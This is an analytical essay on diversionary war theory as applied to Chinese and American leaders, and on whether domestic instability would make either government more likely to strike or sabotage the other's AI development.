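Fravel's *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (2023) concludes that Chinese leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion. But trouble at home can make them react more harshly to challenges from abroad, because they fear that other countries see a chance to exploit their weakness. Chinese analysts call this danger "internal troubles, external aggression", a phrase that refers to the century of decline that began in the mid-1800s, when foreign powers took land and privileges from a weakened empire.

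A leader who wants a diversion is trying to impress people at home, and can choose the time and the opponent. Deterrence is a response to something a rival has done, and it gives a leader good reason to make peace with everyone else.

China's 1962 war with India fits the second description. The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward had killed 20 to 30 million people, and the economy had shrunk by 27% in 1961. In spring 1962, more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled from Xinjiang to the Soviet Union across a border that only 110 Chinese soldiers guarded. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was preparing to attack the mainland. India was setting up military posts in disputed areas near Tibet, where China had only just crushed the revolt.

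China responded by opening talks with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan, and reached draft or final agreements with all three by the end of the year. It also tried to open talks with India after a clash in July, and again in September and early October. India would not negotiate without conditions, and China attacked later in October. A senior Chinese general said at the time that India thought China was "weak and easily bullied". After winning, China withdrew to the line the two sides had held before the offensive.

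A leader looking for a popular war would probably not have tried three times to avoid it or given back land his troops had captured. However, part of the evidence comes from Chinese official histories, whose writers wanted to show that the war was defensive. One army history that Fravel uses has "self-defensive counterattack" in its title. The concessions to other neighbours are more reliable evidence, because they appear in signed treaties.

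Domestic trouble may still have helped cause the war. A Chinese government that had not just been through a famine and a revolt might have tolerated the Indian posts longer, because it would have worried less about looking weak. If so, the war meets the broad test, which is that a secure leader would have stayed at peace, even though nobody was trying to distract the public.

### The harder cases of 1958 and 1969

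In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the river between the two countries. Fravel calls this perhaps the only crisis in modern Chinese history that could count as diversionary. The party historian Li Danhui argues that Mao approved the ambush because he wanted the party united at its congress the next month, where he planned to end the most radical period of the Cultural Revolution.

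Fravel thinks the Soviet threat is a better explanation. The Soviet Union had doubled its troops on China's northern border, and in 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Fravel argues that if Mao had wanted a diversion, he would have acted in 1967, when he was ordering the army to put down unrest in many provinces.

The timing of the ambush doesn't rule out a domestic motive. In 1967 the army was busy, and the country was so divided that a foreign conflict might have made things worse, as Coser's theory would predict. By early 1969 the worst disorder was over and Mao had a party congress to manage, so a diversion would have been safer and more useful. The Soviet threat was real, though, and may be enough to explain the ambush.

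China's 1958 shelling of islands held by Taiwan is another difficult case for Fravel's argument. In a footnote to the 2005 article, Fravel called it perhaps the only clear case of radical domestic politics making China belligerent, and cited a book by the political scientist Thomas Christensen. Christensen argued that Mao wanted an atmosphere of danger to persuade people to work harder and accept sacrifices for the Great Leap Forward, which was just beginning.

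In 1958 Mao was probably using a foreign crisis for a domestic purpose, which shows that a Chinese leader can do so even when his position is safe. He was not about to lose office, so this wasn't gambling for resurrection. He also wasn't distracting the public from a failure, because the failure came later.

### The Senkaku Islands

Japan controls the Senkakus, a group of small uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that China claims and calls the Diaoyu Islands. Two confrontations there allow a rough comparison, because the Chinese leadership was more unsettled during the second.

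In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the islands. Japan usually deported intruders within 48 hours, but this time it arrested the captain and held him under Japanese law. China cancelled meetings, made threats and arrested four Japanese citizens. Japan released the captain after 17 days.

The 2012 confrontation began when Shintaro Ishihara, the nationalist governor of Tokyo, raised money to buy three of the islands from their private Japanese owner. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda decided that the national government should buy them instead, partly to keep them away from Ishihara. China's president, Hu Jintao, personally asked Noda not to go ahead, and Japan completed the purchase two days later.

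China then began regular patrols close to the islands. Fravel's *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (2016) reports that Chinese government ships had entered the waters within 12 nautical miles of the islands only four times before September 2012. Over the next year they made 66 patrols there.

The Communist Party was preparing for a congress that would choose new leaders. In April it had suspended Bo Xilai, a powerful Politburo member, in the biggest upheaval among China's top leaders for more than two decades. Economic growth was also slowing faster than expected. Fravel thinks China reacted mainly because the purchase seemed to strengthen Japan's claim, but that uncertainty at the top gave Chinese leaders an extra reason to be harsh.

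The comparison supports that order of importance. China also reacted strongly in 2010, so it didn't need a leadership struggle to do so. Patrols became less frequent from late 2013, after Xi Jinping had taken over, but they did not stop. If China had wanted only a temporary distraction, it would have had less reason to continue them once the new leaders were in place.

Hall's *More Significance than Value* (2019) gives domestic politics a larger role. Politicians and activists took up the islands as a cause, some out of conviction and others for advantage. This made the islands more important to the public and put pressure on both governments to act, and each government's response increased the pressure on the other. In this way, domestic politics can make a dispute worse without either leader wanting a diversion.

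A 2024 article by Thomas Reilly extends diversionary theory to autocracies and to actions short of war. According to Jongyun Bae's *Editor's Comments* in the same journal, Reilly links bad conditions inside China to periodic worsening of the Senkaku dispute. But Fravel's theory also predicts a harsher response in bad times. To show diversion, a researcher would need cases in which China escalated during domestic trouble even though Japan had done nothing new.

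### Letting people protest

The Chinese government also decides how much anger the public can show. It stopped activists from sailing to the Senkakus in 2004 and 2007, but let them go in August 2012. In 2010, protests took place in smaller cities after Japan released the captain. In September 2012, the government allowed demonstrations across the country, including in Beijing and Shanghai, and some protesters damaged Japanese businesses.

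The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, whose 2014 book is one of Fravel's main sources on these protests, argues that the government can use them to send a signal to other governments. Protests against Japan may turn into criticism of Chinese officials, and the government looks weak if police break up a patriotic march. Because allowing protests is risky, doing so makes it more believable that the government will not back down. By stopping them early, it signals that it wants to compromise. China allowed protests after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

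If Weiss is right, nationalist protests in China are not good evidence that the public is forcing its leaders to act. They are not good evidence of diversion either, because the government may want them mainly for bargaining. An insecure government has particular reason to keep crowds off the streets, since it has the most to fear if they turn against it.

### Harsh words after stock market losses

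The strongest statistical evidence for Chinese diversion concerns relations with the United States. Erin Baggott Carter's *Diversionary Aggression in Chinese Foreign Policy* (Brookings Institution) describes a record of more than 3,000 interactions between the two governments from 1990 to 2010. China was twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States when the Shanghai stock market had fallen 5% to 15%.

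These losses did not mean the wider economy was in trouble. Only 9% of Chinese households owned shares in 2011, and the market did not move with growth, inflation or unemployment. But senior officials and managers of state companies had received valuable shares in return for their loyalty, so a fall in the market cost them money. Baggott Carter argues that Chinese leaders then look for public support, because rivals are less likely to remove a popular leader. This fits Zhang's finding that unrest among the elite is more closely related to disputes than unrest among ordinary people is.

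Baggott Carter estimates that diversion may account for as much as 40% of the conflict that China starts with the United States, which seems too high. Market falls of this size occurred in three months out of twelve. If China started one dispute in each ordinary month and two in each month with such a fall, it would start nine disputes in the nine ordinary months and six in the other three. The months with falls would then have 40% of all disputes, but three of those six would have happened anyway, so the falls would cause only 20% of disputes.

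Most of this hostility consisted of words and gestures. In the first half of 2010 the Shanghai stock market fell by a third, and Chinese officials took a harder line on the South China Sea. The editor of a nationalist state newspaper told the American ambassador not to worry, because the belligerence was "necessary to satisfy the Chinese people". The ambassador predicted that China would "stomp around and carry a small stick". When the market steadied in July, China restored military exchanges and accepted an invitation for Hu to visit Washington.

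Events abroad could also explain this episode. The United States announced a large arms sale to Taiwan in January 2010, and President Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama in February. Both would have angered China regardless of its stock market. The editor's reassurance is also weak evidence, since China had an interest in persuading the United States that its threats were not serious. The fishing boat confrontation began in September, after the market had recovered, so losses among the elite don't explain it.

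Baggott Carter's results are compatible with Fravel's, because Fravel mainly studies armed conflict. Fravel notes that China did not start a violent crisis when the Shanghai stock market fell by almost 45% between June 2015 and February 2016. A leader can criticize the United States for a few weeks and then quietly repair relations, but cannot repair them so easily after sinking a ship.

### What Xi's rivals want

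Baggott Carter expected Xi to use diversion more than earlier leaders because he had made so many enemies. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had ended the careers of many officials, and in 2018 he removed the limit on his terms as president. *Domestic repression and international aggression?*, a Brookings essay from about the same time, also describes an insecure Xi but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that China's elite did not want a conflict, particularly with the United States, and would have treated one as another of Xi's mistakes.

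According to the essay, senior party members since the late 1970s have judged their leaders on political stability, economic development and relations with the United States. A confrontation could damage all three. Xi also had easier ways to answer his critics, such as giving private companies more freedom.

Both arguments depend on the elite being able to remove Xi, but they differ on what would protect him. A burst of nationalism helps him if his rivals fear the public, but gives them an opportunity if they are waiting for a serious error. The second view seems more likely to hold for a war, because everyone would see a defeat. The first may hold for speeches and diplomatic protests, which risk so little that rivals would have trouble calling them a disaster.

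Choosing an opponent is also difficult. Fravel argues that defeating the Philippines would not impress the Chinese public, which would expect to win easily, while attacking Taiwan could end in failure. Leaders face the same problem in the model by Richards and colleagues, where an easy victory proves little. According to the Brookings essay, a formal move by Taiwan towards independence would be an exception, because it could unite Xi's rivals behind him.

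There is also little sign that an unhappy Chinese public wants its government to be more aggressive. Alkon and Logan found no evidence that discontent had this effect in any of hundreds of versions of their analysis. Their survey material about the coronavirus and the economy had strong direct effects on participants, so the result is not simply due to people ignoring the material.

China's leaders also have less need of a foreign distraction because they have other ways to deal with discontent. In November 2022, protests against strict coronavirus controls spread across the country but lasted only a few days, partly because police used mobile phone data to find participants.

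### A slowing country and an insecure leader

Another argument for expecting Chinese aggression rests on national decline. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in a 2023 article that fast-rising powers often expand abroad when their growth slows for a long time. Their governments want new markets and resources, and they may fear that their best chance to change the balance of power is passing. Beckley and Hal Brands have applied this argument to China. They also expect slower growth to make its government rely more on nationalism as "a crutch for a wounded regime", as Fravel quotes them.

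If China attacked Taiwan because it expected to be relatively weaker in ten years, the attack would resemble a preventive war, and even a secure leader might order it. A leader who fears removal has a different, personal reason to act, even if the country's prospects are excellent.

The two motives should also produce different timing. Relative decline takes years, so it cannot easily explain why a government attacks in one month rather than another. Fear of removal can rise suddenly before a party congress or after a purge. There are few historical cases of rising powers that slowed down, and they faced very different opponents, so it is hard to say how much their behaviour reveals about one nuclear power facing another.

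In January 2023 Taiwan's foreign minister, Joseph Wu, said that Xi might create a crisis "to divert domestic attention" or to show that he had achieved something. Weiss's *Don't Panic About Taiwan* (2023) describes how such worries spread as China's economy slowed. A year later Foreign Policy reported that American intelligence analysts were said to be looking for signs of the same danger. It also noted that China had not started a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

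### Before the 2027 Party Congress

The Communist Party will hold its next congress in the autumn of 2027, when Xi will be 74. He has no obvious successor. The months before the 2012 congress were a time of bargaining and suspicion, and Chinese leaders thought Japan was trying to take advantage of it. If Fravel is right, a foreign challenge in 2027 could bring a stronger response than the same challenge a year later.

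The economy is also weaker than it was in 2012. It grew by 5% in 2025 by official figures, about half its average rate in the 2000s. A property slump that began in 2021 has reduced the value of many families' main asset, and property investment fell by about 17% in 2025. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached almost 19% in August 2025. These problems are serious but much milder than the famine of the early 1960s, when China made concessions to most of its neighbours.

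Most unusually, five of the six senior officers who joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022 had lost their posts or were under investigation by January 2026. Xi leads the commission, which commands China's armed forces. The five included Zhang Youxia, the commission's most senior general, who had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam.

An alarmed observer could say Xi has removed the people most able to tell him a war would go badly. He may want a historic success before seeking another term, and may think China's position will get worse if he waits. William Burns, then CIA director, said Xi wanted the armed forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027.

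Sceptics can reply that the ability to invade doesn't imply a decision to do so, and that the purge makes an invasion harder. An attack on Taiwan would require the army, navy, air force and missile forces to work together in an operation that none of them has ever carried out. New commanders need time to learn their jobs, and officers who fear investigation may hide problems. Xi can probably stay in power in 2027 without a war, and a failed invasion might be one of the few things that could remove him.

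The sceptical reading is more convincing for a large war that China chooses to start than for a crisis that begins with an accident or a move by Taiwan, Japan or the United States, because Fravel expects an insecure Chinese government to be most dangerous in such a crisis. The purge would also do less to prevent a blockade exercise, a missile test or a cyberattack, which need far fewer commanders than an invasion.

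All of this depends on how secure Xi is, and outsiders know very little about that. The purge could mean that Xi is strong enough to dismiss any general, or that he was afraid of a plot. The Brookings essay treated rumours that the authorities were closely watching party elites at major meetings as a sign that Xi lacked confidence in his position, and suggested that rival factions were waiting for him to make mistakes. In 2022 he won a third term as party leader and filled the top posts with his allies.

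Past challenges to Chinese leaders also came with little public warning, often at a party conference or an emergency meeting. A foreign government watching for signs that Xi is in danger might see none until he has fallen, or might mistake an ordinary purge for a struggle over his survival.

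## Whether domestic trouble would make a strike on a rival's AI effort more likely

There is no public record of one government attacking another's AI development to stop it from reaching AGI. Any view of how domestic trouble would affect such a decision is therefore an inference from other kinds of conflict.

### How likely a strike is to begin with

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked at three scenarios in which the development of AGI might lead to a preventive war. They concluded that the probability of war was low, but that a state was more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

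This may seem surprising, because a state facing a rival's monopoly has more to fear. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might have new weapons, while a state without it would have to attack a stronger opponent over a danger that might not be real.

The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, from the American research organization RAND, keeps both conclusions but applies the second to preventive "attacks", which could include strikes that don't lead to war. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) quotes its four key variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, their downsides, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The leader's position at home isn't one of the four, but domestic trouble could still affect the last two,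 since a leader who fears removal may weigh the downsides differently or be quicker to assume that a rival is hostile.

According to passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead. RAND also ran exercises on how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). A leader's beliefs about AGI may therefore affect the likelihood of a strike more than their approval rating does.

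*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. A government also seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself at an accelerating rate.

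Fearon doubts that AGI would provide such an advantage. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or block every missile, because nobody could test such a plan under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, the country that loses the race could still deter an invasion, so it has less reason to attack. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so even a false belief could lead to an attack.

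### Threatening sabotage to prevent AI dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Three RAND researchers criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr summarizes their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither rival could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, that neither could be sure when the other's progress had become dangerous, and that each would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war.

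Domestic politics can have more influence on the decision to strike because there is no obvious moment to attack. If intelligence agencies cannot tell a leader whether the danger is six months or three years away, the leader may believe whichever estimate suits their needs.

### How an AI strike differs from past conflicts

Most disputes in the statistical studies carried little risk of destroying the country that started them, but the United States and China could destroy each other's major cities. China's 1969 ambush of Soviet troops is one of the few cases in which one nuclear power deliberately attacked another, but the dispute was over a small island that neither country needed for its survival.

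The attacks described in *Superintelligence Strategy* range from secret sabotage to open hostilities. They would have very different political effects at home.

| Kind of attack | Example | Possible gain in support | Main danger to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Hackers or insiders spoil the long computation that produces an AI model | None while it stays secret | Exposure and retaliation |
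| Open cyberattack | Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or power | Small, because there is little to see | Cyberattacks in return |
| Military strike | Missiles destroy data centres | A rally, if the public accepts the reason for the attack | War with a nuclear power |

Covert sabotage is a poor diversion because the public has nothing to see. Russia's use of separatist violence in eastern Ukraine suggests that a leader can distract the public with attacks they deny ordering, but Russians could see that violence on the news. Sabotage that makes an AI model perform worse than its developers expected would produce no such footage. The attacking government could leak the story later, but it would then lose the protection of secrecy.

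A missile strike would be visible, but the public would have to believe that foreign computers were dangerous enough to justify it. Most Americans thought Iran was a real threat in 2026, but attacking it produced no rally.

A successful strike would also be hard to recognize. A leader who gambles for resurrection needs a victory that voters or party officials can see. Success against an AI project would mean that the rival developed something later or not at all. If the rival reached AGI in 2031 instead of 2029, few people could tell how much of the delay the attack caused, but they would easily see a failed strike that brought retaliation.

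The statistical link between domestic trouble and low-level disputes is therefore weak evidence about an AI strike. The closest AI equivalent of those disputes would be an angry speech, an export ban or a minor cyberattack.

### Benefits that arrive after the leader has gone

A strike on an AI effort could bring retaliation within hours, while the benefit would be protection from a rival that might not have become dangerous for years.

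Suppose a leader cares only about benefits that arrive while they are in office. If the chance of staying in office each year is 0.9, the chance of still being in office in four years is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A benefit worth 1 to the country in four years is therefore worth about 0.66 to this leader today. If the yearly chance is only 0.6, the benefit is worth about 0.13.

| Time until the benefit | Value to a leader with a 0.9 yearly chance of staying | Value to a leader with a 0.6 yearly chance of staying |
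|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| One year | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Two years | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Four years | 0.66 | 0.13 |

If the strike also brings an immediate loss of 0.3, it is worth 0.36 to the secure leader and −0.17 to the insecure one. Only the secure leader attacks, although both face the same threat. This reasoning underlies Glaeser's point that leaders may be too peaceful when a war's benefits come late.

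Insecurity would restrain a leader least when the rival was about to succeed, which is also when the preventive motive would be strongest. In the table, the secure leader values the benefit five times as much as the insecure one does if AGI is four years away, but the difference is less than a quarter if it is six months away.

Both leaders also discount delayed losses. If the rival took two years to retaliate, the 0.3 loss from retaliation would count as 0.24 to the secure leader and 0.11 to the insecure one. The strike would then be worth 0.41 to the secure leader and 0.02 to the insecure one, so both would attack, the insecure one only barely. An insecure leader may therefore worry less about slow consequences, such as a damaged economy or a longer arms race.

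Leaders could also expect to lose so little from deniable sabotage that insecurity makes little difference. In the example, the insecure leader will accept an immediate loss of up to 0.13 and the secure leader up to 0.66, so with an immediate loss of 0.05, even the insecure leader gains 0.08. Leaders are also prone to underestimate what they will lose from a secret operation if they assume that nobody will trace it. Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may be difficult to attribute, which makes it harder to deter them by threatening retaliation.

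Another objection is that a rival's AGI might threaten the whole regime. This would give an insecure leader a stronger motive to strike if they would lose their freedom, wealth or life when the regime collapsed, even after leaving office. Otherwise it may not, because a leader who expects domestic rivals to remove them next year would already be out of office when the regime fell. Other senior officials may expect to outlast the leader and press for a strike.

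The calculation leaves out the leader's concern for the country. A leader who cares whether citizens will be safe under a successor would discount the benefit less. The calculation also assumes that the strike doesn't change the leader's chance of survival, which is reasonable for a secret operation but not for an open war.

### A weakened Xi as the attacker

Xi could fear American AGI even if he didn't expect an invasion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how other governments might react if they thought the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival, for example through devastating cyberattacks or very effective influence operations. If Xi already feared party rivals or unrest, a technology that might help his opponents would seem more dangerous.

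China's history mostly suggests that domestic trouble would make its leaders cautious. They have tended to compromise in border disputes when the regime was in trouble, usually because a neighbour could help them restore control. The United States could offer Xi something comparable, such as trade or easier access to advanced chips. But Chinese leaders have never offered to compromise over Taiwan, and if they came to see AI as equally vital, the border settlements would be a poor guide to how they would act.

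Xi also has personal reasons to be cautious about an open attack. A failed strike on the United States would give party officials who wanted to remove him a very strong reason to do it. A leader who expects prison or death whatever he does may accept more risk, but hitting American data centres would not weaken the Chinese officials who threatened him.

Beliefs about AI may restrain China from a strike, whoever leads it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect China to suddenly fall far behind. These views could change quickly if American AI made an obvious leap.

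Domestic weakness would therefore probably make Xi less likely to order an unprovoked open attack. I have moderate confidence in this because China's history and Xi's incentives both support this conclusion, although none of the past cases involved AI. The evidence on covert sabotage is much thinner. Sabotage needs few people and may seem safe, so Xi might order it about as readily when weak as when strong.

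Domestic trouble could instead make China more aggressive if the United States seemed to be exploiting it. Fravel found that Chinese leaders react more harshly to outside challenges when they feel vulnerable. An American attempt to cripple Chinese AI companies during a leadership struggle could look like such a challenge, and China might respond with sabotage or military pressure that it would otherwise have avoided.

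Some of that pressure could fall on Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there becomes a war. A blockade could slow American AI development while letting Xi present himself as the defender of a national cause, so it is the clearest case in which AI and domestic motives could support each other. But he would also risk failing publicly, as with any other move against Taiwan.

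### An unstable United States as the attacker

The United States may reach AGI first. It would then be in the position that Burdette and Demelash thought relatively more likely to lead to an attack, and its president might want to stop China from catching up.

A weak president would find it harder to sustain an open attack on China than a strong one, because a hostile Congress can hold hearings and refuse to fund it. Congress constrains secret operations less. Patell and Guest explain that the president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving a covert action, and before it begins. But in "extraordinary circumstances" the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and can keep renewing that restriction. The president can also delay notice altogether, as long as the committees are told "in a timely fashion". Presidents and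 Congress have disputed what that phrase means. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

Domestic weakness could therefore make a president more likely to choose hacking over bombing. This resembles the possible explanation for the American statistics that a hostile Congress discourages major operations but not small ones. But in that explanation the president wants to be seen doing something, which secret sabotage doesn't allow.

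The discounting example also needs changing for a president in a final term. Trump's chance of being in office is fairly high until January 2029 and then drops to zero. If an attack in 2027 prevented a Chinese breakthrough in 2031, a later president would benefit. Trump might still value a reputation for having stopped the breakthrough, but hardly anyone would know about a successful secret operation.

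A president with a fixed departure date might also want to attack before leaving, if they believed that Chinese AGI would be a disaster and that the next president would do nothing about it. A president who expected a like-minded successor could wait. This motive is preventive rather than diversionary, but it depends on domestic politics, and studies of term limits don't separate it from the effect of no longer having to face voters.

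More serious instability, such as a disputed election, might make officers hesitate to attack a nuclear power if they were unsure who had the right to give the order. A cyber operation already under way could continue with little attention from the White House. Past American uses of force provide almost no evidence about such a situation.

An unpopular president is probably less likely than a popular one to order an open strike on Chinese AI (low to moderate confidence). Unpopularity may have no effect on covert sabotage or make it slightly more likely (low confidence). The RAND exercises suggest one way even an open strike could get past the usual restraints, because the more aggressive responses would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Participants reached that view because of what they thought AGI would do, and it didn't depend on the president being in political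 trouble.

### China as the target

Domestic trouble in China could tempt the United States to attack. Chinese commanders who had recently replaced purged generals might respond badly, and leaders occupied with a power struggle might miss the early signs of sabotage. An American official who expected China to recover could argue for acting before it did.

The same trouble could make an attack seem unnecessary. An economic crisis might reduce investment in AI, and a purge might frighten researchers or disrupt large projects. If China's government were also willing to compromise abroad, the United States could ask for limits on AI development instead of trying to impose them by force.

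Studies give mixed support to strategic avoidance, the idea that other countries are more careful around a leader who is in trouble at home. Fravel's evidence gives a more specific reason for care with China. An attack that seemed low-risk because China's leaders were distracted could bring more retaliation than the same attack in a year with less domestic trouble.

These points suggest that trouble in China should make a deliberate American strike slightly less likely, if American leaders understand how China has behaved in the past. Confidence is low because they may instead believe the simpler argument that a weak opponent is a good target.

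Uncertainty about Xi's successor works in the other direction. Even if Xi promised not to use AGI against the United States, a future leader could break the promise. American officials preparing for a succession struggle might therefore give little weight to any assurance from the current leadership.

### The United States as the target

Patell and Guest have a simple model of this problem, written about American promises. In it, the United States is about to gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to convince a rival that it won't use that power to threaten the rival's survival. The rival can attack now and accept a loss of *c*, or wait. If it waits, there is a chance *p* that a restrained United States will become aggressive, perhaps under new leaders, and inflict a much larger loss, *V*. The expected loss from waiting is *p* × *V*, so the rival holds off only if *p* is no more than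 *c* divided by *V*.

Suppose China would lose 20 units of value in a preventive war and 100 under American domination. It would wait only if it thought the chance of a change to aggressive American leadership was 20% or less. If it also thought there was only an even chance that AGI would let the United States dominate it, it would accept a risk of up to 40%, so doubts about AGI make a leadership change less likely to provoke a war.

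Political instability in the United States makes American promises less reliable, which in this model increases the pressure on China to attack. The model leaves out the opposite case, in which a restrained government replaces an aggressive one. If Chinese leaders dislike the current president, an approaching election gives them a reason to wait. If the president's party has lost Congress, that may reassure them further, because the next administration might be easier to deal with.

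American politics could also alarm China in ways that American leaders don't intend. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote in describing the American belief in an AI race. Such statements may be meant for voters and companies, but Chinese officials can read them too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that might persuade the United States to race also imply that racing increases the risk of a great-power war. A president who tells the public that winning will bring overwhelming power gives China a reason to try to prevent an American win.

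A quarrel between the president and American AI companies might not reassure China either. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They might make the same assumption about AGI even if the company that built it was fighting the government in court.

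However, an attack on American soil would probably end the divisions that made the country look vulnerable. The largest rallies on record followed attacks on Americans, and Zelenskyy's approval tripled after Russia invaded Ukraine. Congress could then be willing to fund retaliation even under a president with little support. The response might be weaker if China damaged a data centre without killing anyone, especially if many Americans already disliked AI companies.

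American instability probably doesn't make an open Chinese attack more likely, because the United States could still retaliate and might become more united. Instability could make covert sabotage a little more attractive if Chinese leaders thought a divided government would be slow to identify the attacker or agree on a response. Both judgments deserve low confidence. The model gives a reason China might care about a change of American leadership, but nobody has measured how Chinese leaders estimate that risk.

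### Mistaking domestic trouble for a threat

Diversionary theory could contribute to a war if leaders believed it too readily. If American officials wrongly concluded that Xi was about to attack Taiwan or American AI facilities to distract the Chinese public, they might try to disable Chinese computer networks before he acted. Chinese leaders could make the same mistake about an unpopular American president, particularly one who had recently attacked other countries.

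Domestic trouble could be a statistically sound warning sign and still be far too weak to justify an attack. If it tripled the average risk in Chiozza and Goemans's data, a leader would still have only about a 3% chance of starting a crisis in a given year. A rival that struck first every time it saw such trouble would be wrong about 97 times out of 100, and in those cases its attack would start a war that the other leader had not planned.

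Other signs could make the mistake more likely. A government that hides its data centres or spreads them over a wider area may be trying to survive an attack, or preparing for retaliation after launching one. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are difficult to measure, that secret cyberattacks may already have compromised one side's systems, and that fear of a first strike could lead a government to act too quickly in a crisis. If a leader were also in trouble at home, other governments might suspect every motive at once. Their officials would then have only a few days to judge the leader's private position, the state of a secret technology and the purpose of ambiguous military movements.

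Better protection for AI programmes could reduce this danger even if no one knows what an insecure leader wants. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects its AI programme to survive an attack has less reason to strike first out of fear. Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Such promises would help most while both governments expected the next leaders to keep them.

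### Anger over lost jobs

AI could also cause the domestic trouble. If it put many people out of work, their anger would differ from most of the unrest in the historical studies, because governments could respond by restricting the technology that caused it.

Attacking the other country's AI would be an odd way to do this. Destroying Chinese data centres would not give American workers back the jobs they lost to American software. A president could still blame China for forcing the United States to develop AI so quickly, and some voters might believe it. But the president would struggle to make that argument while also promising to win the AI race.

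A pause at home would address the complaint more directly, but if the rival continued, the country that paused might fall behind and face the threat it had been racing to avoid. Public pressure for a pause could therefore make leaders more interested in stopping the rival, by agreement if possible and by sabotage if not. Job losses could increase the risk of a strike in this way even if nobody wanted a distraction.

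An agreement would let both governments slow down together. As in China's border settlements, each government would have something the other needed to deal with trouble at home. Each side's promise to slow down would make it safer for the other to protect its workers. But secret AI development is much harder to detect than a neighbour's closing of a border.

Anger over job losses is therefore more likely to push a government towards a pause or a deal than towards a diversionary strike, although confidence is low because no government has yet faced this choice. Much would depend on whether people blamed AI in general or foreign competition. The scale of the losses would matter too, since a government can respond to limited unemployment with benefits and retraining but might have to do more if whole professions disappeared.

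A deal could still allow force. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow "Protective Actions" against states that continued to develop superintelligence, including narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort after diplomacy had failed. Members would promise not to prevent reasonable actions of this kind, and would review them afterwards to guard against abuse. A government that signed such a treaty to satisfy angry workers could later have to decide whether to support an attack on a country that had refused to stop.
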